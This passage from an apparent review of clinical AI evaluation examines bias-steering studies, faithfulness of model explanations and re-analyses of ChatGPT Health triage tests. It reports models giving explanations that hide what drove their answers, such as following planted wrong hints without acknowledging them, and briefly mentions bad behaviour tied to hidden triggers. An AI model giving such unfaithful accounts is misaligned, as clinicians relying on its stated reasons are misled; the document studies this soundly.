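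The method worked poorly on more realistic tasks. The researchers added a patient's race to real notes and asked the model whether the patient was at risk of a condition. They also added race to short cases and asked whether the patient should receive pain relief. For each answer, they subtracted the model's raw score for "No" from its raw score for "Yes", which gives the log odds of "Yes" over "No". The table shows how much higher this was for Black patients than for white patients, and how much the score difference changed when the researchers removed all the race features they had found (seven in the smaller model, nine in the larger).

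| Task | Model | Black minus white, log-odds of "Yes" | Change in score difference after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 0.15 | 0.8% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2B | 0.18 | 1.1% |
| Pain relief | 2B | 0.17 | 0.01% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 0.51 | 2.9% |
| Pain relief | 9B | −0.20 | 0.3% |

A gap of 0.51 would raise a 50% probability of "Yes" to about 62%, and a gap of 0.15 would raise it to about 54%. All the gaps were statistically significant.

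The last column is a poor measure of failure. If the score difference were 5, eliminating a racial gap of 0.15 would change it by only about 3%, because most of the answer depends on other things. The gaps after removal are better evidence. The gap shrank by 0.05 for fibroids and 0.03 for blood pressure, and did not change for the other three. Removing race features from five layers at once did not significantly improve the results.

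A plain instruction not to make assumptions based on race significantly reduced four of the five gaps. For cocaine abuse, however, it overcorrected and made "Yes" more likely for white patients. A hospital can try such an instruction on any product whose prompt it controls and check the result with counterfactual edits.

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that with realistic notes, information about race may be spread across many features and mixed with clinical information. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), a study of credit decisions, supports the first part of this explanation. Steering showed that demographic information could affect the model's decisions, but sparse autoencoders found no race feature. So a developer who finds no race feature can't conclude that race has no influence.

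Other researchers are trying different ways to suppress irrelevant influences. *Trajectory-Guided Steering* (2026) reports a steering method for clinical classification that reduces, but doesn't eliminate, errors from misleading features. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) describes a method that instead uses features during further training to stop a model from relying on meaningless documentation habits.

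### Copying gender and race between prompts

Activation patching doesn't require a sparse autoencoder. In an earlier study from the same university, *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) used activation patching without one on the open model OLMo-7B. When they asked the model to invent patients, 98% of those with sarcoidosis and 94% of those with multiple sclerosis were female. Among real patients in the United States, the shares are about 64% and 76%.

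They ran the sentence "The patient is Male", saved part of the activation at the word "Male", and copied it into the run that was inventing a patient. To find the right place, they tried each layer and word position and computed

rewrite score = (*p*\* − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

where *p* is the probability of "Male" before patching and *p*\* the probability afterwards. A score of 1 means the change succeeded completely. The best place was layer 18, at the end of the disease name. Copying the activation at its normal strength had little effect, but at twice that strength every invented patient became male. Activations from the words "prostate cancer" also worked, and even changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about professions such as nursing. Race was harder to change, because several layers and word positions carried information about it.

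The researchers then applied the method to predictions of depression risk. They took 1,000 notes about women with anxiety, removed the words that revealed their gender, and asked the model whether each patient was at risk. Patching in "female" produced 3.5 percentage points more "at risk" predictions than patching in "male". In the experiment on race, "Black" produced 8.25 points more than "white". These are averages over four prompts, and the difference for race varied widely between prompts. Some difference by gender may be warranted, since doctors diagnose depression more often in women.

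Ahsan and colleagues also made the comparison by writing the patient's gender or race into the prompt. The difference was 3.6 points for gender, almost the same as with patching, but only 4.3 points for race. They had again doubled the strength of the patched activations, so patching may exaggerate the effect of race. But writing race into the prompt may understate it, because a model can behave more cautiously when a prompt states the patient's race than when it infers race from other details.

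### Directions for groups of diseases

In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) looked for clinical information that a model should use. They took discharge summaries from 17 disease groups, such as circulatory and respiratory diseases. For each group, they averaged the feature strengths over its notes, subtracted the average over all other notes, and converted the result into a direction in the model's activations, which they call a concept centre.

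Eleven open models then chose the group that each patient's main diagnosis belonged to from 17 lettered options. The researchers added the direction for the correct group and measured the change in the probability of the correct letter. They used half of the notes to choose the layer and strength, and tested those choices on the other half. For comparison, they also added random directions of the same size. The table shows the results for six of the models.

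| Model | Probability of correct letter before steering | Change with correct direction | Advantage over random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 37.6% | +6.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 58.1% | +4.1 | +5.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B, base version | 9.9% | +0.6 | +4.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B, chat version | 55.3% | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| MedGemma-4B | 48.3% | +0.6 | −0.3 |
| MedGemma-27B | 49.6% | +1.9 | +2.5 |

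Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that all 11 models use the concept centres causally. Their figures support this for eight, in which the correct direction clearly raised the probability and did better than random ones. The advantage over random directions can mislead on its own, since in the base version of Gemma-3-4B it comes mostly from the damage that random directions did. The researchers attribute the result for MedGemma-4B to using a sparse autoencoder trained on its parent model.

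The published prompt lists most of the disease groups beside the wrong diagnostic codes. For example, "Diseases of the Circulatory System" appears beside codes 460–519, which belong to respiratory diseases, so a heart attack matches one option by name and another by code. If the models received this version, their uncertainty may partly reflect the confusing options. The summaries also included the discharge diagnosis, so the task was closer to classifying a known diagnosis than to working one out from symptoms.

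The study clearly shows that the causal effect of decodable information can vary between layers. Researchers could identify the disease group about equally well from nearly every layer. But in Qwen3-8B-Base, steering changed the probability of the correct letter by 0.283 at some layers and only 0.022 at others where the group was just as decodable. The layer where a probe performs best is therefore a poor guide to where an intervention will work.

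Vaidyanathan and colleagues also steered three models while they wrote a diagnosis in their own words. The correct direction produced 1.1 to 2.3 more correct diagnoses per 100 notes, while the direction for another group reduced the number. A hospital would have to choose the direction before knowing the diagnosis. It could choose by department, but a patient on a heart ward may have pneumonia.

The main experiments add or subtract a direction but never delete it, so they show that the direction can change an answer but not that it is necessary for producing one. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) similarly distinguishes finding a "control handle" from showing that the model represents the concept as a cause of its output. Evidence for the stronger claim would include the same direction working on different kinds of text without changing unrelated answers.

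### Unnatural states and small models

Steering can put a model into a state that no real text would produce, so its answer may reveal little about how it behaves with real patients. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that adding a fixed direction to a model's activations tended to push its predictions away from those that real inputs produce. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes an alternative that follows a curved path through naturally occurring activations.

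Researchers can test for this problem. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compared altered activations with ordinary ones and found that the altered ones stayed within the natural range of direction and size. It also tested an equally large change at the next word position. The change at the original position restored 24.3% of the model's stated confidence, while the change at the next position restored none, so general disruption could not explain the effect.

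Both studies of race instead checked perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is according to another language model. This catches garbled output, but a model in an unnatural state can still write fluently. For the belligerence test, a more informative check would compare the strength of the steered race feature with its strength in real notes that describe a patient as Black.

The models in these studies are also much smaller than those behind the leading chatbots, and even two sizes of one model can behave differently. Gemma 2 2B was more inclined to give pain relief to Black patients than to white patients, while the 9B version was less inclined. So a hospital can't use either result to predict the direction of bias in ChatGPT, but it can use the findings to choose behavioural tests, such as asking a closed product about a patient's belligerence with and without the patient's race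 in the note.

### Explanations in the model's own words

Testers can't inspect the features inside a closed product, but they can ask it to explain its answers. Such an explanation is a claimed attribution, meaning a claim about what caused the answer, and it may be false. For example, a chatbot might say it told the 61-year-old with heartburn to call an ambulance because her jaw aches, even if the jaw pain didn't affect its advice. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) traces the distinction between faithful explanations and merely plausible ones to earlier work on language processing, and identifies clinicians' misplaced trust as a danger of unfaithful explanations.

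*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (Marimuthu, Shraga and colleagues, 2026) evaluated explanations that ChatGPT Health gave in an earlier triage study. The test contained 39 cases, each with and without examination findings and test results. ChatGPT Health chose an acceptable level of urgency in 84.6% of the 78 versions, but an LLM judge found fabricated clinical details in 69.2% of its explanations.

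The 69.2% figure is hard to interpret because the judge counted any symptom, diagnosis or other clinical fact missing from the patient's message as fabricated, including reasonable inferences. A reply telling the 61-year-old that her symptoms could mean a heart attack would count as fabricated, since she never mentioned one. The judge was also a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. It flagged 48.7% of explanations for the symptoms-only versions, but 89.7% when the case included findings and results. If it compared explanations only with the patient's own words, it would have counted accurate references to those results as fabrications.

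Marimuthu and colleagues give two examples as evidence that the judge is reliable. In one, Mistral 7B cited an abnormal blood-clotting result that the patient had not mentioned. In the other, it suggested postpartum depression in a man caring for a six-week-old baby. The researchers call this biologically impossible, but fathers can develop depression after a birth. Physicians would need to review a sample of the flagged explanations to establish how many contain fabrications.

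Marimuthu and colleagues call the share of explanations that add no details to the notes the "faithfulness rate". This rate doesn't measure whether an explanation names what influenced the answer, and testing that requires changing the input. The explanations for the predictions of belligerence, for example, could have cited only real details from the notes and still have been unfaithful.

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, made such changes to 100 exam questions for ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They first took each step of a model's explanation in turn and hid the parts of the question that corresponded to it. Only about 10% of these changes altered the answer. This is weak evidence against the explanations, because exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, and a model may still reach it when one is hidden.

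Their test with misleading hints is more convincing. They added a sentence stating that a wrong option was correct. ChatGPT chose that option in 74% of cases, Claude in 80% and Gemini in 85%, although the models had answered 86% to 92% of the original questions correctly. The hint must therefore have caused most of the wrong answers. Claude acknowledged the hint in about half of its explanations, and the other two almost never did. In a hospital, a mistaken diagnosis in a referral letter could have the same effect, and a doctor reading the model's explanation might take it for an independent opinion.

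In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' written reasoning responds to changes in a question by editing details such as the patient's age or the severity of a disease. When they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness", for example, Llama 3.1 8B continued to discuss the acute form and gave the same answer. After 72.9% of the edits across 11 open models, the reasoning did not mention the new detail and the answer stayed the same.

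That figure does not measure how often explanations are unfaithful. Two clinicians judged that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of a sample of 197 edited questions, so the models were usually right to keep it. Good reasoning need not mention a new age that makes no difference to the answer. A low rate doesn't indicate a good model either, since Meditron-7B had the lowest rate, 26%, but was right only 24% of the time.

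Xu and colleagues found stronger evidence by editing the reasoning. They deleted steps or changed a decisive word, then had the model continue from the altered text. Accuracy hardly changed, and it did not fall when models answered without writing any reasoning. The answers to these exam questions seem not to have depended on the reasoning a clinician would read. This may not hold for every model and task. When Marimuthu and colleagues limited explanations to two or three sentences, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 7B, a model trained to reason at length, fell from 50.0% to 29.5%.

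A tester can check a stated reason on any product by removing it from the case and running the case again several times. If the chatbot gives the aching jaw as a reason for urgency, its advice should become less urgent, on average, when the patient doesn't mention her jaw. To find causes missing from the explanation, the tester also has to change other details, such as the patient's race or a previous doctor's opinion.

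## One triage test examined by all three methods

Researchers have applied behavioural tests, probing and attribution to the same 60 triage cases. The cases come from a test of ChatGPT Health, the health feature OpenAI launched in January 2026. News outlets reported that the chatbot had under-triaged more than half of the emergencies. Other researchers then changed the format of the questions and looked for the effect of format inside smaller models.

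### 960 replies from ChatGPT Health

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, wrote 30 clinical scenarios in two versions each. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. Three physicians assigned each of the 60 vignettes a level of urgency:

- A: monitor at home
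- B: an appointment in the coming weeks
- C: an appointment within 24–48 hours
- D: the emergency department, straight away

For half of the vignettes they accepted two adjacent levels.

The researchers made 16 variants of every vignette. They varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced an obstacle to care, such as a lack of transport, and whether the vignette included a misleading remark, such as a friend's opinion that it was nothing serious. They submitted each variant once, in a new conversation. They asked the chatbot for a short explanation, one letter and a confidence level, and told it to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first.

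On the 30 vignettes with a single correct level, ChatGPT Health did well in the middle of the scale and badly at both ends.

| Correct level | Vignettes | Replies | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (home) | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
| B (weeks) | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
| C (24–48 hours) | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
| D (emergency) | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |

The model chose C in all 33 missed emergencies. It often recommended an unnecessary appointment in the mildest cases, but never sent those patients to the emergency department.

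The 64 emergency replies came from only two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of someone who lacks insulin). ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma attack in 28 of 32 replies and the ketoacidosis in 5 of 32. The published rate of 51.6% is therefore the average of 87.5% and 15.6%, and another pair of emergencies could have produced a very different figure.

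The researchers later added four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection (a tear in the body's main artery). ChatGPT Health under-triaged none of them in 128 replies. Including these replies would lower the overall under-triage rate to 17% (33 of 192). But four scenarios are also a small sample. If each counts as one independent case, the true failure rate for similar emergencies could still be as high as 53%.

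Ramaswamy and colleagues treat the chatbot's explanations as evidence of why it failed. In the asthma case, it described the patient's slightly raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of inadequate breathing, but cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. The explanation is only a claimed attribution until someone deletes that detail and checks whether the answer becomes more urgent.

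### Misleading remarks and crisis banners

The misleading remarks had a significant effect only on vignettes with two acceptable levels. On those vignettes, the chatbot's reply differed from its baseline answer 3.3% of the time without a remark and 13.3% of the time with one. The study's summary reports an odds ratio of 11.7 for this effect, with most shifts towards less urgent care when family or friends minimised the symptoms. But only 21 of the 40 shifts went in that direction, and 8 of the 40 occurred without any remark. Some of the remarks were also falsely alarming rather than falsely reassuring. Of the 32 answers that shifted after a remark, 30 were still acceptable to the physicians.

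One vignette described a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner headed "Help is available", which links to an American suicide helpline, appeared in all 16 replies when the message described only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal laboratory results.

The researchers then tested five more scenarios, bringing the total about suicidal thoughts to 14. The banner appeared in only four. In the three scenarios where the patient had a method in mind, the banner was missing from 80 of 96 replies. That is a serious failure, although the researchers counted only the banner and not whether the reply itself mentioned a helpline.

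Ramaswamy and colleagues also describe the banner's appearance as inverted relative to severity, because it appeared in 23 of 32 replies to a patient with no method in mind. This claim is weaker. The banner appeared for one of the six vignettes with a method and three of the eight without. If the four vignettes with a banner were chosen at random from the 14, at most one would include a method about 41% of the time. In their replies to the journal's reviewers, published in the *Peer Review File*, they say that they found no systematic relationship between the banner and severity.

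### The objections of the reviewers and OpenAI

One of the three anonymous reviewers wrote that patients would not write messages like these prompts, and suggested letting the chatbot answer freely and then sorting its replies by urgency. Ramaswamy and colleagues kept the lettered answers because they are reproducible and leave less room for interpretation, but acknowledged that free answers might contain more hedged advice. They also argued that the vignettes were complete and well organised, so ChatGPT Health was unlikely to do better with real patients. But although real patients may leave out information, a chatbot can ask them for it.

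The same reviewer pointed out that the main claim rested on four emergency vignettes. After the revision, the reviewer added that most of the variations hardly affected the chatbot's answers, so it had not really faced 960 tests.

At the reviewer's request, the researchers also checked whether the chatbot's stated confidence could warn users of a mistake. Its confidence averaged 79.3% when its answers were right and 76.1% when they were wrong. Among replies to the same vignette, they found no significant relationship between confidence and accuracy.

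OpenAI made an objection similar to the reviewer's. According to NEWSru.co.il's *ChatGPT Health занижает серьезность примерно половины экстренных медицинских случаев*, a spokesperson said that ChatGPT Health was designed for a dialogue with follow-up questions, not for a single answer to a prepared scenario. NDTV's *ChatGPT Health Under-Assesses Emergencies, Big Study Warns Of Safety Risks* reports that the company also pointed to its continual updates to the model.

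A hospital considering the product in February 2026 could have concluded that success on classic emergencies did not guarantee success on those that develop gradually, and that it should test the chatbot on several gradual emergencies before relying on it. The hospital could also have required OpenAI to fix the crisis banner. But it had no usable estimate of how often the chatbot would miss emergencies, and could not tell whether the chatbot would have given safer advice in its own words.

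### The same cases in other formats

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, investigated how much the format contributed. They sent prompts to other models through the developers' programming interfaces and did not test ChatGPT Health itself.

The first experiment used five models and 17 new scenarios, which language models had written under a physician's direction. Average accuracy was 63.6% when the models had to follow the exam-like format and 70.1% when they could reply freely to a patient-style message. The difference was much larger in one asthma case, which each model answered 25 times. When they had to answer with a letter, GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models recommended emergency care in 0% to 24% of runs, but in free text they did so every time. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both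 formats.

In an early version of the paper, Fraile Navarro and colleagues concluded from this experiment that format, "not model capability", caused the failures. But the free-text condition had also removed the standing instructions, so the answer format was not the only difference. They then ran a better-controlled experiment and withdrew the claim that natural interaction generally corrects triage failures.

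This time they gave six models the 60 original vignettes. They also rewrote each one in a patient's words without changing the facts, and had a physician check the rewrites. The models answered both versions with a letter and in free text, and two LLM judges converted the free-text answers into letters.

| Wording of the case | Accuracy with a letter | Accuracy in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.8% | 80.6% |
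| Patient's words | 84.4% | 78.7% |

Requiring the models to answer with a letter now improved the score for messages in a patient's words. The researchers report this difference as highly significant, but their tests assume that every combination of model and vignette is independent. All six models answered the same cases, and the vignettes come in closely related pairs. The scores are also less impressive than they look, because level C is acceptable for 38 of the 60 vignettes and a program that always chose it would score 63%.

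Average accuracy also hides the results for the four emergency vignettes. The table shows how often each system recommended the emergency department. Where the two judges disagreed about the free-text answers, the table gives both counts.

| Emergency vignette | ChatGPT Health, letter | Six models, original prompt | Six models, patient's words, free text | Six models, patient's words, letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
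| Ketoacidosis, with findings | 11 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, with findings | 3 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 1 of 16 | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |

The ChatGPT Health figures come from Ramaswamy and colleagues and cover all 16 variants. The six models were tested only on the plain variant, which describes a white man with no obstacle to care and includes no misleading remark. ChatGPT Health missed one emergency on the plain variants of these four vignettes.

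The six models' under-triage rate was 17% with the original prompt, 50% when they answered a patient's message in free text, and 21% when they answered the same message by choosing a letter. The same models could therefore be reported as missing half of all emergencies or about a sixth, depending on the test format.

### Advice that doesn't fit the scale

The four-level scale has no option for seeing a doctor the same day. In free text, the models typically told the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis to check their glucose and ketones at once, to see someone that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The judges were told to ignore the conditional advice and score only the main recommendation, so they often recorded this as C. Every free-text answer counted as a missed emergency recommended same-day care, so accepting that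 answer would lower the under-triage rate from 50% to zero.

Whether it is acceptable depends on the case and on what the patient does next. A clinician who audited a sample of the answers considered two of these same-day recommendations appropriate and safe. The clinician also disagreed with the D label for the asthma cases. That label is harder to defend in the symptoms-only version, which keeps it but removes the findings, including the raised carbon dioxide that is one of the main reasons for urgency. But this is one clinician's opinion, and three physicians set the original levels.

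A conditional plan also gives the patient more to do. By a keyword count, 60% of all free-text answers made more urgent care depend on information the model didn't have, and 37% asked the patient a question. In Bean's experiment with members of the public, many people failed to act on correct suggestions from a chatbot. A plan that a doctor would consider safe may therefore fail when a frightened patient has to follow it. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend testing whole conversations, with the patient's answers to likely questions written in advance, but these tests can't show whether real users would follow the plan.

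The models wrote a new answer for each format, so the researchers can't separate a change in the advice from a change in how the scale recorded it. Clinicians could separate the two by rating the free-text advice and then choosing the closest letter for the same text.

After this study, a hospital could no longer treat 52% as a general failure rate for AI triage, and it had good reason to test a product with the product's own prompt and in the format its patients would use. In a further trial, a longer instruction to reason like a frontline clinician produced accuracies between 66.7% and 90.0% across nine model configurations, so results from one prompt may not apply to another. The study left open how ChatGPT Health itself would have answered in free text. It also couldn't show whether the format affected how a model processed the case or only which answer it chose.

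### Inside three open models

Fraile Navarro also led *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, which used the same 60 cases to look for the format effect inside three open models, Google's Gemma 3 4B and 12B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Each model answered patient-style messages both with a letter and in free text. The researchers also repeated the letter test with the four options in all 23 other orders.

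| Model | Letter, original order | Letter, other orders | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.0% | 69.8% | 71.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81.7% | 76.3% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.0% | 75.4% | 68.3% |

Free text raised the smallest model's score and lowered the scores of the other two, although Qwen's difference could easily be due to chance. Marimuthu and colleagues found a similar split with another format change, a structured prompt, which lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 7B by 20.5 points but raised that of Mistral 7B by 15.4. A hospital therefore can't correct a published score by adding or subtracting a fixed amount for the format.

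Changing the order of the options removed almost all of Gemma 4B's disadvantage. After the change, the model kept the same recommendation 64% of the time but the same letter only 22% of the time. This suggests that it was not simply favouring the letter B, although it had often chosen B when C was right. The researchers conclude that its preference for certain recommendations interacted with the original order of the options. A tester can run this check on any product that answers multiple-choice questions, without access to its weights.

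Gemma 4B was still unsafe despite its better overall accuracy. It missed all four clear emergencies in both formats and chose the emergency department only twice across the 1,380 reordered questions. Gemma 12B recognised two of the four emergencies when answering with a letter and one when answering in free text.

### Urgency at the case and at the decision point

The researchers trained probes to distinguish emergencies from less urgent cases, both at the patient's message and at the decision point, the last position before the model begins its answer. The table gives the AUROC.

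| Model | At the patient's message | Decision point, letter | Decision point, free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.95–0.96 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

The high values at the message show that urgency could be decoded there, but they probably overstate how well the probes would do on new cases. The researchers trained each probe on all but one vignette and tested it on the one left out. Each scenario has two versions with the same correct level, so the training set would still have contained the other version of the test case, and a probe could do well by recognising the scenario. Leaving out both versions together would prevent this. The emergency group also seems to include the 24 vignettes for which C or D was acceptable, since only four were unambiguous emergencies.

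The researchers found no significant difference between formats when they compared the probes at the patient's message, but the test's design made a difference almost impossible. These models process text from left to right, and the answer options came after the message, so the activations at the message were the same in both formats, apart from tiny numerical differences. To find out whether the format affects how a model processes a case, the researchers would have to put the instructions first and compare the probes again.

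The drop at the decision point was about as large in free text as with a letter, so it doesn't explain the format effect either. It also doesn't prove that urgency had stopped influencing the answer. In Qwen, the probe fell to chance, but the model still chose the right letter for 5 of the 8 home-care cases and 12 of the 14 cases whose highest acceptable level was C. Information about urgency must have reached its answers somehow, perhaps in a form this probe could not detect or through later layers that drew on the patient's message again.

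### Attribution to the answer format

To attribute the choice of letter to features inside the model, the researchers used sparse autoencoders. In its usual form, the method they chose estimates the contribution of feature *i* to letter *L* as

*c*(*i*, *L*) = *f*ᵢ · (*d*ᵢ · *u*_L)

Here *f*ᵢ is the feature's strength at the decision point, *d*ᵢ is its direction, and *u*_L is the list of weights that converts an activation into a score for that letter. The calculation leaves out everything later layers do.

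The researchers had identified three features in each model that responded to medical text. These features were active on the patient's message but had zero strength at the decision point in all 60 cases, so their estimated contribution was zero. Features that were strongest on the instructions and answer options accounted for 93.2% of the total contribution, regardless of sign, in Gemma 4B and 91.9% in Gemma 12B.

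These percentages do not mean that the format determined over 90% of the answers. The instructions and options were the same for every patient, so they can't by themselves explain why the model chose A for one and D for another. A feature that is strongest on "Go to the ER now" counts as a format feature, but its strength at the decision point may depend on how ill the patient is. The three medical features distinguish medical text from other text and may carry no information about urgency.

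The researchers also used a natural language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words, on Gemma 12B. At the end of the patient's message, its descriptions were mainly about the medical content in all 60 cases. At the decision point, they were mainly about the multiple-choice format but still mentioned medical content in every case. This is consistent with the model still representing the case there, though less prominently.

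### Steering changed at most two answers

To test for a causal effect, the researchers changed Gemma 4B's activations while it chose a letter. In one experiment, they removed the three features most closely associated with the multiple-choice format. In another, they subtracted the average difference between its activations in the two formats, multiplied by up to four. Neither experiment changed more than two of the 60 answers, and those two moved from C to B in cases where the physicians had accepted either level.

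This resembles the failed attempts by Basu and colleagues to correct missed hazards, but it is weak evidence that the format features have no effect. Removing the three features changed the activations by about 0.4% of their size on average, and even the strongest steering changed them by less than 7%. As a stronger test, the researchers plan to copy whole activations between formats at the decision point.

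A developer of one of these models could conclude from the study that trying different answer formats and option orders should come before retraining the model on more medical data. The probes and features add little to a hospital's deployment decision. They don't show that a model "knew" a patient was in danger and failed to say so because of the format. They also come from other, smaller models, so the cause of ChatGPT Health's errors remains unknown.

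### What remains of the original finding

The 52% rate is not a reliable estimate of how often ChatGPT Health, or any other chatbot, misses emergencies, but the individual errors still matter. Even when the message included laboratory results showing ketoacidosis, ChatGPT Health failed to send the patient to the emergency department in 5 of 16 replies. The later studies give no reason to doubt that this case was an emergency. The asthma result is less certain because the correct triage level is disputed, especially for the version without findings.

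The forced letter cannot fully explain these errors, because another model avoided them in the same format. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 all 16 variants of both symptoms-only emergencies in the original format. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care for all 32 prompts and Claude Opus 4.6 for 16, compared with 17 for ChatGPT Health.

The misleading remarks also look more dangerous in that comparison than they did in the original study. Claude Opus recommended emergency care for 13 of 16 prompts without a remark, but only 3 of 16 with one. Fraile Navarro and colleagues write that the models sent ketoacidosis to the emergency department in every structured run of both sets of cases, but this leaves out seven misses by Claude Opus. Two scenarios are too few to establish how often a relative's reassurance would lead a model to miss an emergency. The result does show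 that a hospital should include such remarks in tests of clear emergencies as well as borderline cases.

The open models' results give some support to the finding that ChatGPT Health over-triages mild cases. When answering in free text, the three models chose the right level for none, two and three of the eight home-care vignettes, no better than when they had to answer with a letter. The forced letter is therefore unlikely to be the only reason that ChatGPT Health recommended so many unnecessary appointments. The absence of significant differences by race is much less informative, because the original data are compatible with an under-triage rate for Black patients from 8 percentage points lower to 14 percentage points higher than for white patients.

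All the findings about ChatGPT Health describe a product from January 2026, which ran on a version of GPT-5-mini. OpenAI has since changed it. According to Ta Nea's *Μελέτη-βόμβα* (2026), the original team planned to evaluate newer versions. Marimuthu and colleagues used answers from an earlier study, so their evaluation is not a retest.

The finding that crisis banners were missing from that product still stands. Neither later study could confirm or refute it, because the banner came from OpenAI's platform and not from the model's reply. To check whether OpenAI has fixed the problem, a tester would have to send the messages through the product that patients use.

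## How to combine results that agree or conflict

A hospital has to make one decision from the results of several kinds of test, and more evidence doesn't always make that easier. In the triage dispute, all three kinds of test together did not establish the cause of ChatGPT Health's errors. A hospital should therefore decide in advance what each combination of results would justify.

### Four patterns of results

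Suppose the hospital wants a chatbot to sort patients' messages by urgency. The chatbot passes the behavioural test if it stays within the hospital's limit for missed emergencies. Evidence from probing and attribution (internal evidence, for short) is reassuring if, say, warning signs changed the advice and irrelevant details did not. It is worrying if the patient's race changed the advice, or if the model appears to treat test messages differently from real ones. Finding that a probe can detect emergencies is not reassuring, because probes also detected most emergencies in models that went on to miss them.

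| | Internal evidence reassures | Internal evidence worries |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour passes | Release for the tested use | Further tests aimed at the worry |
| Behaviour fails | Restriction while the developer looks for the cause | Redesign |

Even the best combination of results justifies releasing a model only for the kinds of patient and message that were tested. When a model passes its behavioural tests but the internal evidence is worrying, the hospital should run a further behavioural test for the suspected problem. For example, if researchers have found that an internal feature representing race affects the model's answers, the hospital can send the same messages with and without the patient's race and compare the answers.

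When the chatbot fails a behavioural test but the internal evidence is reassuring, the hospital can have a nurse read every message, or use the chatbot only for tasks where it passed. The fault may be easy to repair, perhaps with a different prompt. When the internal evidence is also bad, a small repair is less likely to be enough, because a fault inside the model probably affects cases that the test didn't include.

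For a closed product, the hospital will usually have no internal evidence, and it shouldn't treat the lack of it as reassurance. It has to rely on behavioural tests and on checks of whether those tests are valid.

### Can internal evidence excuse a failure?

In the table, worrying internal evidence can delay a release after the model passes its behavioural tests, but reassuring internal evidence can't permit a release after the model fails them. The main reason is that patients receive only the model's advice. If a chatbot tells the 61-year-old with heartburn to buy a stronger antacid, the fact that a probe could detect the emergency in its activations doesn't make her any safer. Behavioural tests also leave most possible messages untested, so internal evidence can suggest where a model that passed might still go wrong, whereas a model that failed has already done so.

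Engineers who assess safety-critical software also have to combine different kinds of evidence. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) describes safety arguments with two "legs", such as a mathematical proof that a program has no faults of a certain kind and a long series of realistic tests. If a test reveals a fault of that kind, confidence in the proof drops to zero. Probing and attribution provide much weaker evidence than a mathematical proof, so they give even less reason to discount an observed failure.

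The best counterexample is a failure caused by the test format. Gemma 3 4B's low triage score came partly from the order of the answer options, and Basu and colleagues' scoring program counted many suitable replies as missed hazards. In such a case, attribution might show that the order of the options affected the answer more than the symptoms did, and this internal evidence would seem to excuse the failure.

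However, in both examples researchers corrected the result with further behavioural evidence, by reordering the options in one case and rereading the replies in the other. Internal evidence could have helped them decide where to look, but they couldn't have learned from it what the model would do in a better test. The original failure still counts if the product uses the same format, as a triage form with four buttons would. A more natural format doesn't always help, since the six models that Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested missed more emergencies when they answered in free text than when they answered with a letter.

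Internal evidence can give a tester reason to doubt a failure, but only a better behavioural test can overturn it. The tester has to repeat the passes as well as the failures. If the tester repeats only the failures, a chatbot that misses each emergency 10% of the time by chance would appear to miss only 1%, because nine in ten of its failures would become passes on the second attempt.

Internal warnings can also be false alarms. In the audit by Liao and colleagues, implausible influences rarely decided the diagnosis. If thorough tests aimed at a warning find no effect on the advice, the hospital can reasonably release the product. It should be slower to do so if tests may be unable to provoke the suspected fault, such as bad behaviour that depends on a hidden trigger.

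### Averages and gates

Averaging is the simplest way to combine results, but it can hide a poor result on an important test. Suppose one model catches 60% of emergencies, has a probe AUROC of 0.98 and scores 0.91 on some measure of how well it uses evidence. A second model catches 90% of emergencies but scores 0.80 and 0.70 on the other two measures. The first model has the higher average, 0.83 to 0.80, although it misses four times as many emergencies.

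Averaging makes sense when several studies estimate the same quantity. *Occupational differences in COVID-19 incidence, severity, and mortality in the United Kingdom* explains that researchers pool similar studies in a meta-analysis because they expect similar findings and want a more precise estimate. A hospital could pool two tests of missed emergencies if they used similar cases and formats. But the share of emergencies a model catches and a probe's AUROC measure different things, so their average has no clear meaning.

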